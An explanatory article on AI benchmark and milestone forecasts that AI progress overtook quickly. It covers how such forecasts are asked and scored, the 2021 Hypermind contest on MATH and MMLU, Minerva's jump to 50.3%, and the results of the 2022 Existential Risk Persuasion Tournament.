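# AI benchmark and milestone forecasts overtaken within a year of being made

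## What counts as an overtaken forecast and how a miss is measured

An AI forecast is a dated, checkable statement about what AI systems will be able to do. Since 2021, contests, tournaments, expert panels and public bets have produced many numerical forecasts. AI systems reached some of the predicted levels far sooner than the forecasters expected, in a few cases within weeks of the forecast.

Most of these forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The best published score on a benchmark at a given date is the state of the art, and a benchmark forecast is a prediction of that score. A milestone forecast is a prediction of an event, such as an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students. The two types overlap, since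 "the first system to score 90%" is a milestone defined on a benchmark, and organisers often ask for both at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey in which one panel forecast both the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and near-term progress on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete.

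### How people ask and settle a forecast question

In the simplest kind of forecast question, forecasters predict a value on a given date. In *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), for example, users of the forecasting website Metaculus predicted what the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems would be on several given dates. Forecasters seldom answer with one number. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025, each participant gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. A forecaster expects the outcome to fall below their 25th percentile in a quarter of cases and below their 50th in half (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

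That 50th percentile is the forecaster's own median. A group's "median forecast" is usually the middle one of these individual medians. If five experts have medians of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 90%, the group's median is 60%, which doesn't show how uncertain each expert is or how much the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues estimated that individual uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation in their panel's forecasts and disagreement between experts made up 51%. A result can therefore look very surprising compared with the published median and still be well within the range that many of the panelists thought possible.

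An organiser can also ask for a date (when will an AI system first do this?) or for a probability (will one do it before 2030?). A full answer to the date question also answers the probability question. For example, someone who gives an event a 10% chance of happening by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2032 has given both a median date of 2032 and a probability for 2027. Working from probabilities to dates takes guesswork. Earlier expert surveys that fixed the years asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so an analyst who wants a figure for a nearer date has to extend the curve backwards. Murphy and colleagues point out that this requires assumptions about the curve's shape and generally leaves no room for sudden jumps, which is a problem for anyone studying those jumps.

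Resolution is the decision, under criteria set beforehand, about what the outcome was. Metaculus holds that everyone should know in advance which outcomes count. For a benchmark, this means deciding whether a system may use a calculator or run code, whether a developer's own claim is enough, and by what day the score must be public. Even careful organisers run into problems. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI use in school lessons from their analysis because too many participants had misread it. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes a question that became void when OpenAI removed the risk category it referred to. Epoch AI later corrected one of the benchmark scores it had published.

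### Three meanings of "overtaken"

The word covers three situations, which differ a good deal in how much they should embarrass a forecaster.

One kind of overtaken forecast is a prediction of the state-of-the-art score about a year ahead that turns out too low. This can happen early. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that by the end of 2024, the top score on one mathematics benchmark had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025. Even a forecaster with perfect judgement would see half of their medians exceeded, because a median is the value as likely to be exceeded as not. A miss is therefore better measured by how far the result lay above the median and how much probability the forecaster had given to results that high.

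A more striking case is when forecasters expect a milestone or score to be several years away, and an AI system reaches it within a year of their forecast. They badly misjudged the pace of progress even though their information was nearly current.

Some long-range forecasts are met years early, but more than a year after they were made. The olympiad forecasts of 2021 and 2022 are examples. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, roughly three to four years after those forecasts, so they don't count as overtaken within a year. They were still wrong by years, and a forecaster revisiting the question in 2024 would have had much more evidence than one writing in 2021.

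Whether a forecast was overtaken within a year depends on when it was made, not when it was published. Murphy and colleagues launched their panel in June 2025 and released their paper that November, so counting from the paper would date the earliest answers up to five months too late. On Metaculus, participants can revise their forecasts while a question is open, so the crowd's forecast can change from day to day. The MATH question was open from 4 July 2022 to 29 June 2025, and any comparison has to state which day's forecast it uses.

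### Who makes the forecasts

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record. Most of those in the AI studies earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency. Others earned it through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their advantage lasted over several years of tournaments, so it was not luck. The questions were mostly geopolitical, though, and whether the skill carries over to AI benchmarks has to be tested.

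Organisers usually compare generalist forecasters with domain experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of the subject and not for a forecasting record. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that asked specialists and generalists to persuade one another over four months. "Expert" is a broad term, however. Of the 339 experts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, and 187 were economists and policy specialists, so the median forecast from such a panel is not the view of the people who build AI systems.

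Machine-learning researchers come closer to that description. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly surveyed them about when AI would reach various milestones, including in papers from 2018 and 2024. When these surveys paid participants, the amount did not depend on accuracy. Murphy and colleagues tie part of the reward to accuracy and cite earlier work in which people forecast better when paid this way.

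On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. An open crowd, such as the one on Metaculus, involves no trading. Anyone may join and give a probability or a distribution, and the site combines the answers. The crowd can be small, as on one question about a reading-comprehension benchmark, where Metaculus shows only 11 forecasters.

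Individual analysts also publish forecasts, and some later score their own. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a Planned Obsolescence blog post, the writer scored ten of her January forecasts five months before the year ended. An individual can explain the reasoning behind a number far better than a group can. But comparing one person with a group's median is slightly unfair to the person, because taking the median cancels some individual errors. The Forecasting Research Institute put the gain in accuracy from taking the median at about one standard deviation in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its review of a 2022 tournament.

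Finally, mechanical rules provide a baseline for judging human forecasts. A no-change forecast assumes that the current value will persist, while trend extrapolation extends the past rate of change. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% a year ago and is 30% now. The no-change forecast for next year is 30%. Extrapolation gives 40% by adding another ten points or 45% by multiplying by 1.5 again, so a person still has to choose between the two methods. Epoch AI noticed this problem in its survey, where participants' extrapolations on one benchmark differed.

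Both rules are hard to beat on questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that then fail to happen, and the Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions in its tournament were of this kind. The no-change rule does worse on benchmarks because the state of the art is the best score so far. Barring a correction, that score cannot go down, so "no change" is the lowest forecast anyone could sensibly make.

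### Four measures of error

The gap in percentage points, which is the actual score minus the median forecast, is easy to understand but somewhat misleading near the top of the scale. A result of 25% against a forecast of 10% and a result of 95% against a forecast of 80% are both gaps of 15 points, but in the second case the system makes only a quarter of the mistakes the forecaster expected. A forecast of 90% can never be more than ten points too low. For quantities with no ceiling, such as revenue or the length of a task, a ratio is a better measure.

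The probability a forecaster gave to the outcome shows how much reason they had to be surprised by it. For a yes-or-no question, this is the probability they put on the answer that came true. For a score or a date, the chance of hitting any exact value is tiny, so the natural choice for an overtaken forecast is the probability of a result at least as high, or at least as early, as the one that occurred. A forecaster whose median was exactly right gets 50% on this measure, so 50% indicates a good forecast rather than a guess.

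Two measures of time remain, and it is easy to mix them up. Elapsed time runs from the forecast to the event. Lead runs from the event to the forecast's median date, and so measures how early the event came. Take two invented cases:

| | Forecast made | Median date | Event | Elapsed time | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | January 2023 | January 2031 | January 2024 | 1 year | 7 years |
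| Forecast B | January 2021 | January 2028 | January 2025 | 4 years | 3 years |

Forecast A set a distant target that was met within twelve months, and forecast B was a long-range forecast that was met early. The lead is how long before the forecast date systems reached the result. For score forecasts, it can be calculated if the forecasters gave values for several years, by finding the year in which they expected the score that systems have already reached, but not if they gave a value for only one date.

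### The log score

Probabilities need a common scale of cost, because the difference between 2% and 10% matters far more than the difference between 52% and 60%. The log score provides one. In the definition used by scoringutils, a software package for evaluating forecasts, it is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit:

log score = log₂(1/*p*)

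where *p* is that probability. Lower is better. An outcome given 100% costs nothing, each halving of *p* adds one bit, and an outcome given 0% costs an infinite amount.

Suppose Anna gives an AI milestone a 10% chance of happening this year, Ben gives it 2%, and it happens. Anna's score is log₂(10), or 3.32 bits, and Ben's is log₂(50), or 5.64 bits. Ben's score is 2.32 bits higher because he gave the milestone one-fifth of the probability Anna did.

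If the milestone had not happened, Ben would have scored slightly better than Anna, with a penalty of 0.03 bits against her 0.15. He gains about 0.12 bits on her each time such an event doesn't happen and loses 2.32 each time one does. Over many similar questions, his 2% forecast therefore beats her 10% only if fewer than about one event in twenty happens, which is how the rule penalizes overconfidence. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

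Other proper scoring rules can rank forecasters differently. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose Anna and Ben each repeat their earlier answer on 200 questions, and 11 of the events happen. Lower totals are better, so Anna wins under the log score, with 65.3 bits to Ben's 67.6, but Ben wins under the Brier score, with 10.64 to Anna's 10.80. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* explains that the ranking depends on the rule, so one should choose a rule that fits one's idea of a good forecast. The log score is the better fit for overtaken AI forecasts because the complaint against the forecasters is that they gave too low a probability to what then happened. No rule, though, can distinguish a bad forecaster from an unlucky one on a single question,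 because events that deserve a 2% probability still happen one time in fifty.

### Why a list of misses is not a failure rate

Someone who correctly gives 2% to each of a thousand events will see about twenty of them happen, and a list of only those twenty would make an excellent forecaster look bad. This distortion is a selection effect, caused by picking cases because the forecast failed. Such a list doesn't show how many forecasts were made, and it leaves out those that overestimated progress. Participants in the 2022 tournament, for example, were too optimistic about climate technology, and *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements, includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. Long-range forecasts introduce another bias, because until the median date has passed, events can only show that the forecast was too slow.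 Calculating a failure rate requires a set of questions fixed before anyone knows the answers, with every result reported.

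## The 2021 forecasting contest on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, to run a contest on AI progress. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, funded the contest. Entries closed at the end of September, and 60 to 70 people took part.

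Participants forecast the state of the art on four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, giving each forecast as a probability distribution. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four dates with more money on the later ones. This averaged roughly $80 per participant per benchmark, or $20 per question, which is not much for careful work.

Planned Obsolescence calls these participants superforecasters, but not all of them had earned the title in a tournament. Eli Lifland, who published his own entries, said he had not.

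Two of the four benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos, and robust CIFAR-10 tests whether it can classify small images that someone has altered to fool it. The other two, MATH and MMLU, became the standard tests for later forecasting exercises on language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text.

### What MATH and MMLU test

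*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American secondary-school mathematics competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. A system has to produce its own answer rather than choose from options, and a program compares it with the correct one.

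In one of the sample problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must work out how many different pairs he could pick. One pair has two yellows and six pairs have different colours, so the answer is seven. The arithmetic is trivial, but the solver has to notice that the yellow marbles are interchangeable and split the problem into cases.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. The best language model got 6.9%, compared with 40% for a student who disliked mathematics and 90% for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who lost marks only through arithmetic errors.

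*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects at secondary-school, university and professional level. One physics question is about a solid disk rolling down a slope without slipping, and the solver must choose the fraction of its kinetic energy that is rotational (one third). Guessing gives a score of about 25%. According to Planned Obsolescence, expert level is 89.8%, and GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model when the test appeared, scored 44%.

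The disk question needs a short derivation, but most MMLU questions test knowledge. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark's 14,042 questions, cites a 2024 finding that writing out their reasoning first does not improve models' scores on MMLU and sometimes lowers them. This matters for the forecasts because a new reasoning technique could greatly raise MATH scores and leave MMLU scores nearly unchanged.

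### The June 2022 results

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result | Gap in points | Position in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | far upper tail |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | far upper tail |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | towards the upper tail |
| Robust CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | towards the lower tail |

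Progress beat the forecast on three benchmarks and fell short on one. The results for MATH and MMLU lay outside the combined forecast's 90% credible interval, the range it gave a 90% probability of containing the result. If that interval left 5% on each side, the forecast gave each benchmark less than a 5% chance of a score as high as the actual one, a penalty of more than 4.3 bits each on the log score. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters considered a score of even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely.

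A well-calibrated forecaster with four independent questions would see two or more results outside such intervals about 5% of the time. But these questions weren't independent, because large language models set the record on both MATH and MMLU. Anyone who underestimated such models would probably miss both, so these two misses are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than two unrelated misses would be.

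The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasters made their predictions.

- Predicted gain: 12.7 − 6.9 = 5.8 points
- Actual gain: 50.3 − 6.9 = 43.4 points
- Ratio: 43.4 / 5.8 ≈ 7.5

Progress on MATH over those months was therefore about seven and a half times what the forecasters expected. The same ratio for MMLU depends on the starting score. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), a post of Steinhardt's own forecasts, lists three candidates from 2020: 43.9% for GPT-3 with a few worked examples, 48.9% for a smaller model called UnifiedQA, and 53.9% for GPT-3 with extra training. Measured from these scores, actual progress was 1.8, 2.3 and 4.3 times the predicted gain, respectively, all well below the ratio for MATH.

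The MMLU forecast failed sooner. On 8 December 2021, about ten weeks after the contest closed, DeepMind's Gopher model scored 60.0%, a level that forecasters had expected to be out of reach even in June 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla raised the score to 67.5% in March 2022.

The contest's MATH forecasts for later years were 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. On a straight line between the last two, the score reaches 50.3% at about the end of May 2025. The lead, as defined earlier, was therefore about 35 months, and the 50.3% record came nine months after the contest closed. That record was 1.7 points below the 2025 forecast. AI systems had passed 52% by 30 June 2023, when the best score was 69.6%, so the four-year forecast was overtaken within 21 months.

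The MATH result depended partly on an accident of timing. Google published the 50.3% score on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The best published score until then was 6.9%. Had Steinhardt set the deadline one day earlier, forecasters would appear to have overestimated progress on MATH by 5.8 points. Their 21% forecast for 2023 would still have been far too low, but the contest would not have shown this for another year. When benchmark scores rise in jumps, the forecast error on a single date depends partly on whether that date falls before or after a jump.

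### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The record came from Minerva, a family of models that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They started with PaLM, Google's general-purpose language model, whose largest version has 540 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They then trained it further on technical text, about half from scientific papers and half from web pages containing mathematics. This text kept its formulas intact, while earlier collections of web text had often removed them.

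At test time the researchers showed Minerva four problems with worked solutions, then a new problem. The model wrote out its working before giving an answer. One question asked where the line parallel to y = 4x + 6 through the point (5, 10) crosses the y-axis. One version of Minerva wrote the equation of the new line, simplified it and set x to zero. The official solution reached the same answer, −10, by a different route. Only the final answer counted, so a correct answer reached by faulty working would also have scored.

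The last factor was majority voting. The largest model attempted each problem 64 times, with some randomness, and the researchers took the most common final answer. This works because wrong attempts tend to scatter over many answers while correct ones agree. If the correct answer is −10, and 20 attempts reach it while the other 44 are scattered over two dozen different numbers, the researchers would choose −10 even though most attempts were wrong.

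| System | MATH score | Gain over the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Best published result before Minerva | 6.9% | |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% | +1.9 |
| The same model after training on technical text | 33.6% | +24.8 |
| The same, with majority voting | 50.3% | +16.7 |

Model size contributed little to the gain. PaLM had several hundred times as many parameters as the model that set the earlier record but scored only two points higher. The technical text accounts for over half the gain, and voting accounts for most of the rest. These figures don't isolate the effect of writing out the steps, which the other two techniques relied on.

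### Whether forecasters could have foreseen it

Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the MATH benchmark, had given the forecasters reasons for caution in 2021. They found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% if the trend continued. They concluded that large gains would require new algorithms. They also found that making models write out their solutions before answering lowered the scores.

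The middle-sized Minerva passed 40% with about 6 × 10¹⁰ parameters. The estimate was explicitly about scaling alone, so this result does not refute it, and the call for new methods proved right. But a reader in 2021 could easily have assumed that needing new algorithms meant a long wait, and new methods arrived within months.

Most of them arrived after the contest had closed. Lewkowycz and colleagues credit papers from 2022 for majority voting and for the style of step-by-step prompting that worked, and Google announced PaLM in April 2022. Forecasters could not have named this combination of methods, but they did have hints. Researchers had shown in 2021 that models improved a great deal at programming and mathematics after training on material from those fields. Hendrycks and colleagues had also found that extra mathematical training let a small model match one 130 times larger, although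 both scored only about 5%.

A forecaster could also have looked at how scores on new benchmarks usually change. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH by mid-2021, so the low score was weak evidence that the problems were too hard for models. The reader thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. It seems forecasters should have allowed for a jump, even though they had no particular reason to expect one by June.

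Existing models had also improved more than published scores showed. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available language model, and it scored 19.1%. That beat the 12.7% forecast without any of Minerva's special training, but nobody had previously published a comparable score for the model.

### The width of the forecast distributions

Hypermind's software may be partly to blame. On certain questions, the interface capped how wide a distribution participants could enter, which would make the combined forecast look more confident than they were. Lifland complained about the cap at the time in his notes on MMLU.

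He later estimated that there was perhaps a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He had not reached the cap on MATH. The tool did stop him from combining several distributions into one with a longer upper tail, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile anyway. The objection therefore weakens the case against the forecasters on MMLU but has little effect on the case on MATH.

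Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026. Its members used software that allowed a distribution of any shape. The June 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so they had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score that year. Low pay and a clumsy interface can't explain why their forecast was so low. In a talk later in 2022, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt still described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted.

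### The June 2023 round

After criticising the forecasters, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for 30 June 2023. He and his research group spent an hour on them in July 2022, and he published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*.

He estimated the MATH score in several ways. Extending the past rate of 2.9 points a month gave 85%, but progress on benchmarks usually slows after a first leap, and 60% of that rate gave 71%. Adding up likely improvements to Minerva also gave about 71%. One of these was a better way of choosing among the model's attempts. The 62-billion-parameter version produced a correct, properly reasoned solution at least once in 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, but majority voting found the answer on only 43%. He also allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress. After seeing the Metaculus crowd's median of 74%, he raised his own median to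 73%, with an 80% range from 55% to 90%.

For MMLU, he noticed that Minerva did much better than the record holder, Chinchilla, on science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. A model with both sets of strengths would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points over Chinchilla and score 74.2%. He expected further gains and settled on a median of 82%. Hypermind's median was then 72.5%, below that combined score, and he said at the time that it looked too low. Google's Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% that October.

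The results were 69.6% on MATH, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that Lightman and colleagues had trained further on mathematics, and 86.4% on MMLU, from GPT-4 itself. Errors in the table below are the forecast minus the result, so a negative number means the forecaster underestimated progress. The two mechanical rules at the bottom use the June 2022 scores and Steinhardt's estimates of past progress, 2.9 percentage points a month for MATH and 1.2 for MMLU.

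| Forecast made in July 2022 | MATH median | Error | MMLU median | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | +3.4 | 82% | −4.4 |
| Metaculus | 74% | +4.4 | close to Steinhardt's | about −4 |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | −5.5 | 72.5% | −13.9 |
| No change | 50.3% | −19.3 | 67.5% | −18.9 |
| Trend extrapolation | 85.1% | +15.5 | 81.9% | −4.5 |

Steinhardt and Metaculus came closest. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He rates Metaculus slightly higher because its crowd expected a little more progress on MMLU, but two questions are too few to establish a difference that small. Hypermind's failure on MMLU is clearer, since the result was again far outside its distribution even though its forecasters had until 14 August, a month longer than the others. On MATH, Steinhardt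 rates Hypermind above himself, despite its larger error, because its distribution was narrower than his and still included the result.

Plain trend extrapolation did as well as Steinhardt on MMLU and much worse than anyone on MATH. Progress on MMLU had been fairly steady, but there had been almost none on MATH until Minerva. Judgement about the slowdown reduced the forecast error on MATH by about 12 points.

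The figures for MATH also depend on the contest rules. Lightman and colleagues had a better method of choosing among attempts, as Steinhardt had anticipated, and it added about ten points. Steinhardt excluded that score because the method was trained on data that the rules did not allow. If he had counted it, the result would have been roughly 80%, higher than every human forecast in the table. That August another group reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with the ability to run code, and readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether such a score should count. One argued that a calculator spoils competition problems, because a short script can try a thousand candidates until one fits. Another replied that the Metaculus question did not rule it out.

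Steinhardt also indirectly ranked the participants of the 2022 tournament run by Karger and colleagues, who had forecast the two benchmarks for 2024 and 2030 but not for 2023. He compared their answers with the newer Metaculus forecast for 2024 and placed the tournament's AI experts behind Metaculus and himself, its superforecasters behind the experts, and Hypermind last. He was therefore ranking his own forecasts, and the rules also gave him the final say on ambiguous MATH results, an arrangement he had called "a bit sketchy". However, the public medians and results independently support the gap between Hypermind and the two leaders.

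### Would machine-learning researchers have done worse?

After the first round, Steinhardt claimed that the median machine-learning researcher would have been even further off than Hypermind's forecasters, whose predictions were far too low. In August 2021 he had found their forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 startlingly high, and had written that he was not sure the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He also believed that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, and some of his students thought the difference was large. If both things are true, the typical researcher's forecast would have been lower than Steinhardt's, which was already lower than the forecasters'.

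The evidence is thin because Steinhardt had not recorded a numerical forecast in 2021 and his comparison with his colleagues rests on impressions. He adds one anecdote about a person who told his group that MATH was pointless because its problems were too far beyond what models could do. Planned Obsolescence reports that a search for similar advance predictions by other researchers found none. The closest published statement is in the MATH paper, which Steinhardt co-wrote, but its pessimism applied only to building bigger models with existing methods.

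A year later the tournament gave Steinhardt some reason to change his mind, since its AI experts appeared to have forecast better than its generalists. He suggested that researchers who volunteer for a tournament may be unusually good at forecasting, and that people take more care over a formal forecast with a little money attached than over the casual remarks he had relied on before. He also noted that Minerva came out shortly before the first forecasts were due, and the experts may simply have heard about it sooner.

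## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. This is the tournament in which Steinhardt found AI experts ahead of generalists. AI benchmarks were a small part of it. Most of its 172 questions concerned threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and some were about dates as far off as 2100. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change one another's minds, and whether people who forecast the next few years well also hold distinctive views about the far future. In September 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

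### Participants, stages and rewards

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were domain experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI-risk forecasts with the institute, reverses the two figures, but her own table shows 88 superforecasters answering a single question, more than the 80 her figures allow. The experts specialised in different risks, and only about 30 answered the AI-risk questions as AI experts, so the expert medians on AI risk come from a small group.

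Forecasting had four stages. The typical participant submitted their first forecasts in July and their last in October, and in between worked in a team, comparing and debating forecasts with the other members. Each team wrote a summary of the main arguments on both sides. Forecasters could revise their answers until 31 October 2022, so elapsed time is measured from that date.

The institute rewarded accuracy and also gave prizes for good written reasoning. It could not wait until 2100 to pay people, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other forecasters will say. Suppose a superforecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening but predicts that the experts' median will be 5%. She does well if their median is close to 5%, regardless of her own forecast. The method relies on the hope that people who are good at predicting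 other forecasters' answers are also good at forecasting the event.

The tournament mostly failed at persuasion. Astral Codex Ten's 2023 blog post *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill so that the two groups would reach shared estimates, and reports that they did not.

### The AI questions

Four of the resolved questions concerned AI capabilities. Two were about MATH and MMLU, the benchmarks from the Hypermind contest, and one was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The fourth used QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of several thousand words. Its questions are meant for someone who has read the whole passage, and its hard subset contains those that people tend to get wrong after skimming. Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on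 the hard subset* (2022) deducted a third of a mark for each wrong answer, so that blind guessing among four options would earn nothing on average. A system that got 80% of the questions right and the rest wrong would score 73.3.

For the benchmarks, participants forecast the best score in 2024 and in 2030, giving percentiles as well as a median. Readers can use these percentiles to estimate how likely a forecaster thought a given result was. The AI experts' median for MATH in 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, so they gave a 50% chance to a score above 80% and a 5% chance to one above 95%. A score of 86% is two-fifths of the way between those points, so linear interpolation gives a 32% chance of a score at least that high. A normal distribution through the same two points gives about 26%. Because the choice of curve changes the result by several points, a published probability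 with a decimal place may suggest more precision than the method supports. For date forecasts, the chance of olympiad gold by July 2025 is likewise the share of the distribution that lies before then.

The table below gives the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for the actual outcomes. The last two columns convert these probabilities into bits. A forecaster whose median was exactly right would score 1 bit.

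| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts, bits | Superforecasters, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.2 | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts assigned the outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The experts' probability for the QuALITY outcome was close to 50%, so they made almost no error there.

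These misses are milder than those of the Hypermind forecasters in 2021, whose 90% intervals excluded the first MATH and MMLU results. In the tournament, even the superforecasters gave every benchmark result more than a 5% chance, which puts each result inside a 90% interval. Steinhardt had expected larger misses. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that in August 2023 the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the AI experts'. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%. By the institute's figures, neither score exceeded either group's 95th percentile.

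### How soon AI systems passed the forecasts

The AI experts expected a score of 80% on MATH in 2024. At the end of June 2023, the best score that Steinhardt accepted was 69.6%. In August 2023, less than ten months after the tournament closed, GPT-4 was reported to have scored 84.3% with the ability to run code. AI systems therefore overtook the experts' forecast within a year if running code is allowed. Otherwise, the forecast was not overtaken before the second half of 2023.

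The superforecasters' median forecast for MATH was lower than the experts'. Steinhardt notes that the superforecasters left a wider gap between their median and their 95th percentile than the experts did, and the Metaculus probabilities imply that their 95th percentile was lower than the experts'. Their median was therefore under 80%, so the August 2023 score exceeded it too, subject to the same condition.

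The Metaculus crowd's median forecast for MMLU in 2024 was 90.2%. The crowd also saw an even chance that the result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, which must therefore have been about 90%. OpenAI published GPT-4's score of 86.4% in March 2023, less than five months after the tournament closed and more than a year before the date in the question. That score very probably exceeded the superforecasters' median. Otherwise, their median and 95th percentile would have been less than four points apart, which is unlikely given that the record was then 75.2%.

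In a comment on Steinhardt's post, one participant said they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public did. A company can hold a result for a long time before announcing it, so an outside forecaster is partly predicting when the company will publish. The superforecasters can't be blamed for not knowing an unpublished score, but it is fair to expect them to allow for the possibility that one existed.

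The superforecasters did worse at the first stage, when their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the 50.3% that Google announced for Minerva at the end of June 2022. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva. He allows that some may have run out of time, but still takes the figure as a sign of miscalibrated intuitions. At least one forecaster later found his account of the Hypermind contest and wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" The superforecasters raised their MATH forecast considerably by the end, so their final figures already include a correction for one large surprise.

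AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, 33 months after the tournament closed. This is well outside the one-year limit, but both groups of forecasters had given it less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

### The cost of training

Participants also forecast how much developers would spend on the most expensive training run, the computation that produces a model. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the superforecasters' median for 2024 as $35 million and the experts' as $60 million, and compares them with figures from Epoch AI. Few AI experts answered these questions. If Epoch AI's estimate of $60 million for 2023 is right, spending passed the superforecasters' 2024 figure at least a year early.

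The groups also expected slow growth afterwards, between about 6% and 20% a year at the widest, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. The comparison is a little unfair because Epoch AI had access to research published after the tournament. The difference matters because people use such figures in longer-term forecasts. Epoch AI's model of when AI will transform the economy gives a median of 2036 with Epoch AI's inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'.

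For 2030, both groups put the cost of the most expensive training run at roughly $100 million to $180 million. In *Language models surprised us*, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper (2023) called this a massive underestimate and predicted a run costing over $1 billion by 2025. The groups' estimates look too low even without that bold forecast. Starting from $60 million in 2023, the cost would pass $180 million in 2027 at the slow end of Epoch AI's range of growth rates, and in 2025 at the fast end.

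The teams gave plausible arguments for low numbers. Some forecasters said that the cost of the largest training runs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting budgets, and that better algorithms and cheaper chips would offset the growth of models. Others thought that a shortage of text would keep models small. These were reasons to expect costs to rise more slowly, but they did not rule out a developer deciding to spend ten times as much because the last model had worked so well.

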